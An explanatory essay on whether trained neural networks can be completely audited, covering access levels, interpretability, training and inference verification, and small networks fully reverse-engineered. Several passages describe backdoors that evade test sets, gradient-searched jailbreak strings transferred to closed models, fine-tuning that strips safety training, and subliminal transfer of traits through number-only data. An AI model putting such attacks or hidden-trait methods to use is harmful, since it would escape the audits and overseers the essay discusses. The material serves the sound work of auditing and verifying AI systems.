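# Can a trained neural network be completely audited by inspecting its weights and code?

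## What a trained network is and what a complete audit would have to show

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input numbers may encode a photograph or a question, and the output numbers may encode a label or the next word of an answer. The program repeatedly multiplies numbers together, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed rule. A common rule is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is a unit that computes one such sum and applies the rule to it, and the result for a particular input is the neuron's activation. The multipliers, and some constants added to the sums, are the network's weights, or parameters.

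Engineers choose a network's architecture, meaning how many neurons there are and which ones feed into which, but nobody writes its weights by hand. Programmers write the inference code, which loads the weights and computes an output from an input, and the training code, which sets the weights using data. That data was usually made for some other purpose; for a language model, most of it comes from people who wrote web pages. Training begins with random weights. The training code runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, and computes the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each weight would affect the error. The code then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example.

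The part of a trained network that people write can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, published in February 2026, is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes its opening comment, "This file is the complete algorithm." That is accurate, but the file contains no trained weights. In *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, the programmer Kartones ran a version of it on a list of 32,033 names. Training set 4,192 weights in 1,000 steps, and the program could then make up names. The same 200 lines will make up village names if they are trained on a list of villages.

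### The same code with one sign changed

A much smaller network shows how far the code leaves the behaviour open. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and has two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). Its inference code is one line:

output = v1 · relu(a1·x1 + b1·x2) + v2 · relu(a2·x1 + b2·x2)

The six letters a1, b1, a2, b2, v1 and v2 are the weights. Suppose training has set them so that the line becomes

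output = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

If x1 is the larger input, the first neuron outputs the difference and the second outputs zero. If x2 is larger, the reverse happens. Either way, the network outputs the absolute difference between the inputs, which is 2 for both (5, 3) and (3, 5). Changing v2 from 1 to −1 makes the network compute x1 − x2 instead, which is still 2 for (5, 3) but −2 for (3, 5).

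A device could use this network to compare two temperature sensors and sound an alarm when the output exceeds 10. With the original weights, the alarm would sound whenever the readings were more than 10 degrees apart. With the flipped sign, it would stay silent at readings of 3 and 15, because the output would be −12. Both versions of the device would run the same inference code, so someone who inspected only that code could not tell them apart.

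### Three meanings of "complete"

An audit compares a system with a standard. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as giving assurance that a company's statements are accurate, or that the company meets the standards that apply to it. Under either definition, the auditor needs something to check against, which for the alarm could be the sentence "the device sounds whenever the readings differ by more than 10 degrees, and at no other time."

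A complete audit could mean accounting for the role of each weight and each line of code in the computation. It could also mean knowing what the system does on every input it may receive, or determining whether it satisfies each clause of its specification. For the alarm, inspecting six weights is enough to do all three. The argument by two cases covers all of the infinitely many pairs of readings and settles the specification's only clause.

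An inspector who can explain every part of a program usually still can't certify everything about its behavior. Take a program that starts from a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. From 5 it goes to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each instruction is easy to explain. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops for every starting number. ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics done by AI agents, has a proof from September 2026 that some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 in at most 10.46 times their natural logarithm in steps. The full conjecture remains open, so an inspector who understands the whole program still can't certify that it always stops.

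A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always stops, so its difficulties are different, but knowing its parts is still not the same as understanding its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare someone studying a network to a physicist who knows every particle and can move each atom at will. The researcher has the exact weights and can repeat every experiment perfectly, yet, they write, "we do not understand the system." They use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm it follows and the goal it serves. Researchers understand a neural network's implementation, matrix multiplication, essentially completely, but they do not know the algorithm.

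If a network has few possible inputs, a tester can try them all without understanding its parts or looking at its weights. For example, if the two sensors report whole degrees from 0 to 99, there are only 10,000 possible pairs. This approach is impractical even for short text. The little name generator accepts sequences of up to 16 symbols from an alphabet of 27, so there are about 8 × 10²² sequences of full length. Testing them at a billion per second would take about 2.5 million years.

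Even full knowledge of a network's behaviour can leave it unclear whether the network meets every clause of its specification. If the alarm's specification also includes "the device must be suitable for domestic use," calculation can't show whether the alarm complies until someone defines "suitable." A clause such as "the manufacturer obtained its training data with consent" concerns the network's history, so two networks with identical weights could differ on it.

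### What an auditor can reach

Auditors describe their access to a system in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Casper and colleagues made the first full case that black-box access is not enough, and they added a category for access to information beyond the model itself. The table follows their classification.

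| Access | What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks developed on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | An interface that runs any analysis but does not release the weights | Gradient-based attacks; study of internal mechanisms; further training |
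| White-box | The weights themselves, with activations and gradients | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, documentation, training data, the developer's own test results | Review of data and methods; better-aimed tests |

In this scheme, an audit of "weights and code" combines two kinds of access, white-box for the weights and outside-the-box for the source code. Other writers define these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the training data and the pipeline that produced the model, and grey-box access means access to a deploying company's logs and prompts but not to the model's internals. A report of a "white-box audit" therefore needs to list what the auditor had access to.

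The basic logical argument against relying on queries is that, without further assumptions, a finite number of them can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. The result also depends on which queries the tester chooses. A tester who tried the flipped alarm only on pairs where the first sensor read higher would pass it every time. Casper and colleagues point to backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, as a kind of failure that typical test sets miss.

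White-box access helps most directly with the search for failures. An auditor with gradients can calculate which change to the input pushes the model towards a forbidden output, instead of guessing. The calculation is harder for text, because words do not vary smoothly the way pixels do, but approximate versions work and find gibberish-like strings that no human tester would think to type. Casper and colleagues recount that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an openly available model and then trying the result on the closed one. An auditor with white-box access can also train the model further. A small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training almost entirely, which shows that the harmful capability was still present but dormant.

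These methods still find failures one at a time. For evidence that a failure is absent, Casper and colleagues look to the model's internals. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals can train a classifier to guess, from the activations alone, which of the two the user has claimed to be. If no classifier can do it, the model has no trace of the information to act on. The logic is good, but an auditor can only report that the classifiers tried so far have failed. A capable language model also very probably does encode what a user has just told it, and a classifier that detects this information shows little about whether it affects the model's answers.

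Not all auditors want access to a system's weights and code. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a commercial algorithm auditor's reply to Casper and colleagues, argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who will fix it should find out where or why. The post also rejects the charge that black-box auditors depend on invented test inputs, since they can often obtain the full record of how a system has treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice, and treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. For a question such as whether a hospital's software has treated black patients worse than white ones, mathbabe's view seems like common sense, because the record of decisions is the best evidence there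 is. But a complete audit also has to cover inputs that nobody has sent yet, which the record does not include.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers often depend on black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that outsiders also have little time, citing two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, that had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice on the lowest. At the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor at that level would still be far from knowing what the model does on every input.

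### Weights as a compiled program

An auditor who has the weights still has to make sense of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to do this, by explaining a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

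The field's main analogy is reverse engineering. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that is nearly unreadable. A patient engineer who has only the binary can often work out what the program does. In Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron (or a combination of neurons) to a variable.

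This comparison gives a reason to expect that reading could succeed where testing cannot. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, but a program's text does not grow with it, and engineers understand software by reading that text. The name generator, for example, has 8 × 10²² full-length inputs but only 4,192 weights. The comparison also explains why a weight means nothing in isolation. An instruction to add 5 to a variable is uninformative until the reader knows what the variable holds. Likewise, a weight connects two activations and is uninformative until the reader knows what they represent. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah showed a car-detecting neuron in an image network. Its incoming weights look arbitrary until one knows that the earlier neurons detect features such as windows and wheels, and that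 the weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

The comparison is weakest on source code. A binary was compiled from source code that a programmer understood, so the reverse engineer knows that a readable version exists. Olah said in the talk that with a neural network "there was never anything like source code in the middle." Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term Principle of Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that would fill this gap, which is that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that the whole project is intractable without it. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* defends the comparison by treating training as a compiler whose source is data, and it points out that being unable to write something does not mean being unable to understand it. That is right, but it shows only that people might be able to understand a network, not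 that they can.

Memory is the other weak point. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent one thing each, partly because programmers find that convenient. Some neurons do too, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. An engineer who cannot divide memory into variables cannot say what the instructions do to them. Olah warned that until researchers understand superposition, unknown behaviours could always appear suddenly.

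AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the approach has failed for years to provide insight into AI behaviour because its founding assumption is flawed. That is too harsh if applied to every result, since Olah's group understood the curve detectors in one image network well enough to rewrite the circuit from scratch. But a circuit is a small part of a network, and Olah expected a whole network to be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

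*Correction: in the paragraph on mathbabe's reply, the garbled clause about the hospital's software should read "mathbabe's position is persuasive: the record of decisions is the best evidence there is."*

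## What the code, the training data and the training record can establish

A developer can give an auditor the inference code, the training code, the data and any records of the training run. People wrote or chose nearly all of this material, so the auditor can read it much as engineers read other software. The auditor can use it to answer some questions that the weights leave open, including a few that nobody could answer from the weights alone.

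### What the code settles

Inference code lists the exact operations, so an auditor can see what each weight multiplies and in what order. It also contains whatever the developer has added around the network. A chatbot's code, for example, may add instructions to the user's message, filter the answer, or run a tool such as a web search when the network's output triggers one. Suppose the temperature alarm with six weights has an extra line of code that keeps the siren off between midnight and 6 a.m. An auditor who studied only the weights would pass the device and miss a fault that is obvious in the code.

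Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the system card (a document about a model's tests and safeguards) that Anthropic published in June 2026 for its model Claude Fable. According to the card, when a separate classifier detected people using Fable to develop frontier language models, Fable's behaviour would silently get worse. An auditor with only Fable's weights could not have discovered the classifier. Forethought concludes that companies should take guarantees about inference as seriously as the documents that set out how they want a model to behave.

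Code can also support a claim about every possible input, even if nobody understands the weights. The name generator can output only the 27 symbols in its alphabet, so it will never print a digit. Likewise, if a chatbot's code includes no tool for sending money, the chatbot can't send any. These limits cover only what the program does directly, so the chatbot's text may still persuade a reader to send money.

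Training code contains the objective, the measure of error that training reduces. For the name generator, the objective is to make each next letter of the training names as probable as possible. An auditor can learn very little from this about which names the network will generate. The alarm's training code might reduce the squared difference between the network's output and a target listed in the data. For readings of 3 and 5, the same code pushes the network towards the absolute difference if the target is 2 and towards plain subtraction if it is −2. If the first sensor reads higher in every training pair, both functions fit the data perfectly. Which one the network learns then depends on the random starting weights, so even the code and data together do not determine what it learned.

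### The case against relying on disclosure

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, considered computer systems that decide whose taxes to audit or who gets a visa. They concluded that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that such a process is fair.

Part of the case that disclosure is not sufficient applies to all software. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, remained for two years in code that anyone could read, and commercial tools designed to find that class of error missed it. The same line of code can also do very different things depending on the version of a library it uses. Machine learning makes this problem worse because the decision rule is not in the code. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is immediately out of date. Even someone who has read the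 rule may not know whether the agency used it in their case.

The "not necessary" claim rests on two tools from cryptography. A commitment is a short string that someone computes from a file and publishes. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the publisher can't later produce a different file that matches it. An agency could commit to its decision program before it knows who will apply, then reveal the program to a court if a dispute arises. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed file has some property without revealing the file. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a contractor who proves that she paid enough tax on a sale without revealing the price.

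They use these tools mainly to establish procedural regularity, which means that the agency fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone. They are clear that this does not make the rule a good one. A lender could commit to a terrible network, apply it consistently and pass. Their objection to treating source code as sufficient evidence is even stronger for neural networks, but their alternative leaves most of a complete audit undone, because someone still has to find out what the network does.

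### What reading the data can miss

If the rule comes from the data, an auditor might try reading the data. Anthropic did this with a representative sample of data from the later stages of its models' training. In October 2026 the company wrote that the process had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and that a more recent check had again flagged nothing. These results are mildly reassuring, but they can't show that the data is harmless, because data can change a model in ways no reader would notice.

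Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 examples.
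3. They train a "student" model on those examples, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to the student, 100 times each, and count how often the answer contains the animal's name.

Students sometimes pick up the teacher's preference, even though an auditor who read all 10,000 examples would find only numbers. The table gives results for wolves with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The baseline was 8.9%. The system prompt, the text placed before a conversation, told the model that it was either Qwen or ChatGPT.

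| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Highest share of answers with "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |

These are the highest figures across several settings of LoRA, a training method that uses few resources. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, giving the new matrix W₀ + (α/r)BA. B and A are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises and then falls as the rank grows. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it never appeared for dolphins. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

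Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning fragile, and their results give little reason to think that it happens whenever one model is trained on another's text. But these results can't rule it out for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service works. The fragility also makes the trait easy to miss in testing. A tester who used the Qwen prompt would see no preference for wolves in the student in the table's last two rows.

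Schrodi and colleagues, whose work Nief and colleagues build on, traced the effect to the places where teacher and student would predict different tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The effect vanished when they left those tokens out of training. An auditor could not find these tokens by reading the data more carefully, because nothing about a digit shows whether it is one of them. The auditor would have to run the models to identify them.

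### Showing that the weights came from the code and data

So far the auditor has assumed that the developer handed over the right files. The auditor can check this directly by training the network again and comparing the results. The name generator does its arithmetic one step at a time, so a second run with the same random seed, list of names and setup should produce the same weights.

Two training runs with the same code and data can end with different weights, even without any tampering. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Large models train on many processors at once, which split long sums into pieces and may combine them in a different order on each run. The tiny differences that result can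 grow, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this often slows training. Otherwise, an auditor comparing two runs has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

Retraining a frontier model would also cost roughly as much as the original training. A scheme called proof-of-learning checks only part of the run. The trainer saves intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records the data used between them. A verifier picks some stretches of the log, repeats the training from one checkpoint and checks whether the result is close to the next. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the verifier can recognise a false one, checking k of them at random finds at least one with probability about 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. When 1% are false, 100 checks find a false stretch 63% of the time and 300 checks find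 one 95% of the time. When only one stretch in 10,000 is false, 300 checks find it about 3% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a few harmful examples can be enough to do damage.

A log that passes does not prove honest training either. *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the scheme to scientific work, cites research showing that a cheat can construct a passing log with less computation than honest training takes. *OVIG* (2026) notes that many replay checks reduce a whole stretch of training to a single distance between endpoints. Storage is another difficulty. One checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) judges the original scheme impractical at scale because it must record the weights so often.

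Signatures and commitments make a log harder to alter. Kroll and colleagues point out that a log is an ordinary file, so its owner can rewrite it to describe events that never happened. A digital signature shows who vouched for an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have recorded something false. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore has trainers commit to their data and the course of training beforehand, which makes it harder to invent a false history afterwards.

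*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes letting a verifier control part of the process. The verifier would rerun portions of training inside its own pipeline, isolate the developer's functions from one another and substitute a gradient calculation that it knows to be correct. It could then concentrate on the code that computes the network's output. The verifier would still need some way to check the data, especially data that another model generated.

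Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee in principle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed files. This would suit checks on a network's history, such as whether a developer kept a promise not to train on patient records. But *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models, and *Training Witnesses* lists several that work only for tiny architectures. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the method can work for frontier models. They also acknowledge that no technical means of verifying training exists yet, so rules based on the amount of computing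 power used in training depend on companies' own reports.

### Showing that an answer came from the weights

An auditor who has examined a file of weights still needs to know that the server answering users is running that file. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives this as a reason to develop verifiable inference, which would show whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. Compiling a model for particular hardware or storing its weights at lower numerical precision can change its behaviour, so the auditor needs to examine the version that the developer deploys.

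In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The proof is a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The user can check it without having the weights or the hardware to run them.

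*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, using a single H100 processor. The proof for one request took up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checked it in about 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 93.6 gigabytes and 17.7 hours of checking for a calculation on 1,000 tokens with the same model, although the hardware and the task were different. The remaining obstacle is the provider's overhead, which *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts at 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for everyday use but might be acceptable for occasional spot checks.

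Anthropic is also trying cheaper methods. Its October 2026 update describes a separate prototype that checks whether outputs in its live service come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless glitch. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could give high assurance.

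Any of these methods can succeed even if the model behaves badly. A valid proof shows that certain weights produced an answer, but not that they are safe. It also covers only the calculation that the provider set out to prove. A filter like the one around Claude Fable could be outside that calculation, so the auditor would still need the inference code.

### Trust in the tools

Every check described here uses software that somebody else wrote. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why this matters in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He starts with a harmless example. A compiler for the language C is itself written in C, and he wants it to recognise "\v" as the code for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. He puts the number 11 in the compiler's source and compiles it. He can then replace the 11 in the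 source with "\v", because the compiled compiler already translates "\v" to 11. Each later version gets the number from the compiled version before it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

Thompson showed that unwanted behaviour can persist in the same way, so reading a program's source can't establish that the compiled program is free of it. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He used a compiler as his example, but the same doubt applies to the program that loads the software and to the processor's microcode, and he expected problems to be harder to detect at each lower level.

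Nobody builds a modern training system alone from the chips up, so an auditor has to trust some parts without checking them. Hardware that protects a running model from its operator only changes which parts those are. In the design Anthropic has described for such hardware, a keyserver, the machine that controls the encryption keys, determines which environments are trusted. The company is exploring whether other organisations could run independent keyservers. A user who checks a FlashProve proof at home still has to trust the checking program, the compiler that built it and the processor that runs it, though that is much less to trust than a provider's entire data centre.

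## Networks small enough to understand completely

For a few tiny networks, researchers have worked out from the weights what the network does and how often it fails. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of test cases for this kind of analysis. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights. It tried hard to understand one with 432 weights, but failed.

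The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 4, 9, 7 the answer is the third position. These are recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time and carry a list of activations, the hidden state h, from each step to the next. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers computes:

- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = relu(W·hₜ + U·xₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1
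- scores = V·hₙ

U, W and V are grids of weights. U (d weights) multiplies the new number, W (d × d) multiplies the old state, and V (n × d) turns the final state into one score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. With two neurons (d = 2) and two numbers (n = 2), the network has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights.

### Ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC hand-built a network that always finds it, with U = (1, −1), W = (−1, 1; 1, −1) and V = (1, −1; −1, 1), where semicolons separate rows. After the network processes both numbers, its hidden state is relu(x₁ − x₀) and relu(x₀ − x₁), the same pair of neurons as in the temperature alarm. The scores are x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second. For the inputs 5 and 3, the scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

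The trained network is a slightly unbalanced version of this one. It gets about 1 input in 13,000 wrong, and ARC derived that figure from the weights:

1. Rescale the neurons so that U is exactly (1, −1). This leaves every output unchanged.
2. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The network is right when Δ is positive for x₀ > x₁ and negative for x₁ > x₀.
3. The ReLUs split the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights.
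4. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁. Checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that Δ has the right sign throughout.
5. The other two wedges straddle the line. There, Δ changes sign in exactly the right place only if a₀ = a₁. In the trained network they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

The network therefore switches its answer along a line tilted very slightly from x₀ = x₁, and it is wrong in the two thin slivers between those lines. Each sliver spans about 1/4,096 of a radian. ARC's test inputs come from a normal distribution, so they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The predicted error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle, (2/4,096)/2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

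This analysis is a complete audit in all three senses given earlier. It accounts for all ten weights and covers infinitely many inputs. It also shows that the network can fail only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%. An auditor whose specification tolerates errors on near-ties could pass the network.

### Two ways to grade an explanation

ARC counts a description of a network as an explanation only if it yields a mechanistic estimate, which is a figure for the network's performance deduced from its structure rather than generalised from sample runs. Such estimates can be very crude. If a network has to choose between ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

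One measure is squared error for a given amount of compute. The obvious way to estimate accuracy is to run the network on N random inputs and count the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs typically miss by about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it gets equally close with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, can always do at least as well as random sampling on any computing budget.

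The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unaccounted for. A yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone the other way costs one bit. The total also includes any surprise left in the network's actual accuracy once the estimate is known. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the weights. For the ten-weight network the account is:

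| Step | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | 22 |
| The actual accuracy, given all this | about 0 |
| Total | 40 |

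ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. This judgement is the weak part of the argument because ARC did not measure the bits of optimisation independently. The size of the weights sets an upper limit, but ten weights stored at 32 bits each take up 320 bits, far more than 40.

Checking wedge by wedge doesn't scale, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with a network's depth and the checks would soon require far more bits than the weights contain. A list that long would be correct, but closer to a table of results than to an explanation.

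### From 32 weights to 432

The 32-weight network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, ARC considered a pure wedge-by-wedge account inadequate, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. This gave two estimates of the accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and ARC could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure than before that it has reached full understanding, but it learned enough to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

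The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for neurons that depend on only a few others and found that neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated pair. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one (or zero, if none was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. Neurons 7, 6 and 1 depend on these two. The table applies ARC's formulas to the sequence 6, 7, 5, 2.

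| Number read | Neuron 2: record before this number | Neuron 4: amount by which this number beats it | Neuron 7: record minus this number | Neuron 6: the same, ignoring the previous number | Neuron 1: the same, ignoring the number before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. In the last row, neuron 1 leaves out the 7 and measures from 6, so its value is 4 instead of 5. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maxima and is 99% accurate.

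The analysis stalled there because most of the other 11 neurons have strong connections to many neurons, so they don't separate into small groups. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of its hand-built one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximations, and their errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. As a result, ARC has no adequate mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy. Knowing what five of the 16 neurons do is not enough to derive why the network is right 95.3% of the time and not, say, 85%.

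### Attempts on the 432-weight network

After this failure, ARC publicly challenged others to find a method that uses the network's structure to estimate its accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. A method that always answers "95.3%" would be right for this one network by accident. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies.

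Two readers of ARC's *AlgZoo* soon posted partial results. One fitted the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit was good (R² = 0.992, though nearer 0.95 on some subsets), but the reader could only partly explain how the weights implement the formula and had not looked at large parts of the network.

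The other reader, Martin Keane, got further. When he set every input except the largest two to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. He described the hidden state as moving along a spiral, with the output weights converting its angle into a position. A smaller correction encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Another commenter asked him to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights and not just observing them. Keane replied with code that replaces the network's later steps with a single matrix for each arrangement of the two largest numbers. He wasn't sure that he had done what was asked, and the code computes hidden states, not an error rate.

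The challenge still appears to be open. ARC's later estimators can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, but *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists narrow networks and trained networks among the open problems. ARC's subsequent contest with the platform AIcrowd is also about random networks. Language models might now make faster progress than human readers. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra passed all 448 of their small-network tests whose answers follow from the weights alone. However, 241 of its 243 failures on their other tests involved weights learned from data.

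### Addition around a circle

The best-known earlier case of complete reverse engineering is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 comes to 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers (the type of network used in language models) that had learned this task. They found that the networks treat addition as rotation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

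1. Convert each input a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa) for a few frequencies ω, each a multiple of 2π/113. This gives a a position on a circle.
2. Combine the two inputs with the identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and the matching one for sines.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, and it handles the wrap-around at 113 automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. With a single frequency, the best wrong answers would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one. Adding up several frequencies widens the gap, and the networks used between three and eight.

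These networks also show grokking, in which they first memorise their training examples and then, much later, suddenly start to get new examples right. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, the parts responsible for the sudden improvement were already forming before it happened. An auditor who looked only at test scores would not have seen them forming.

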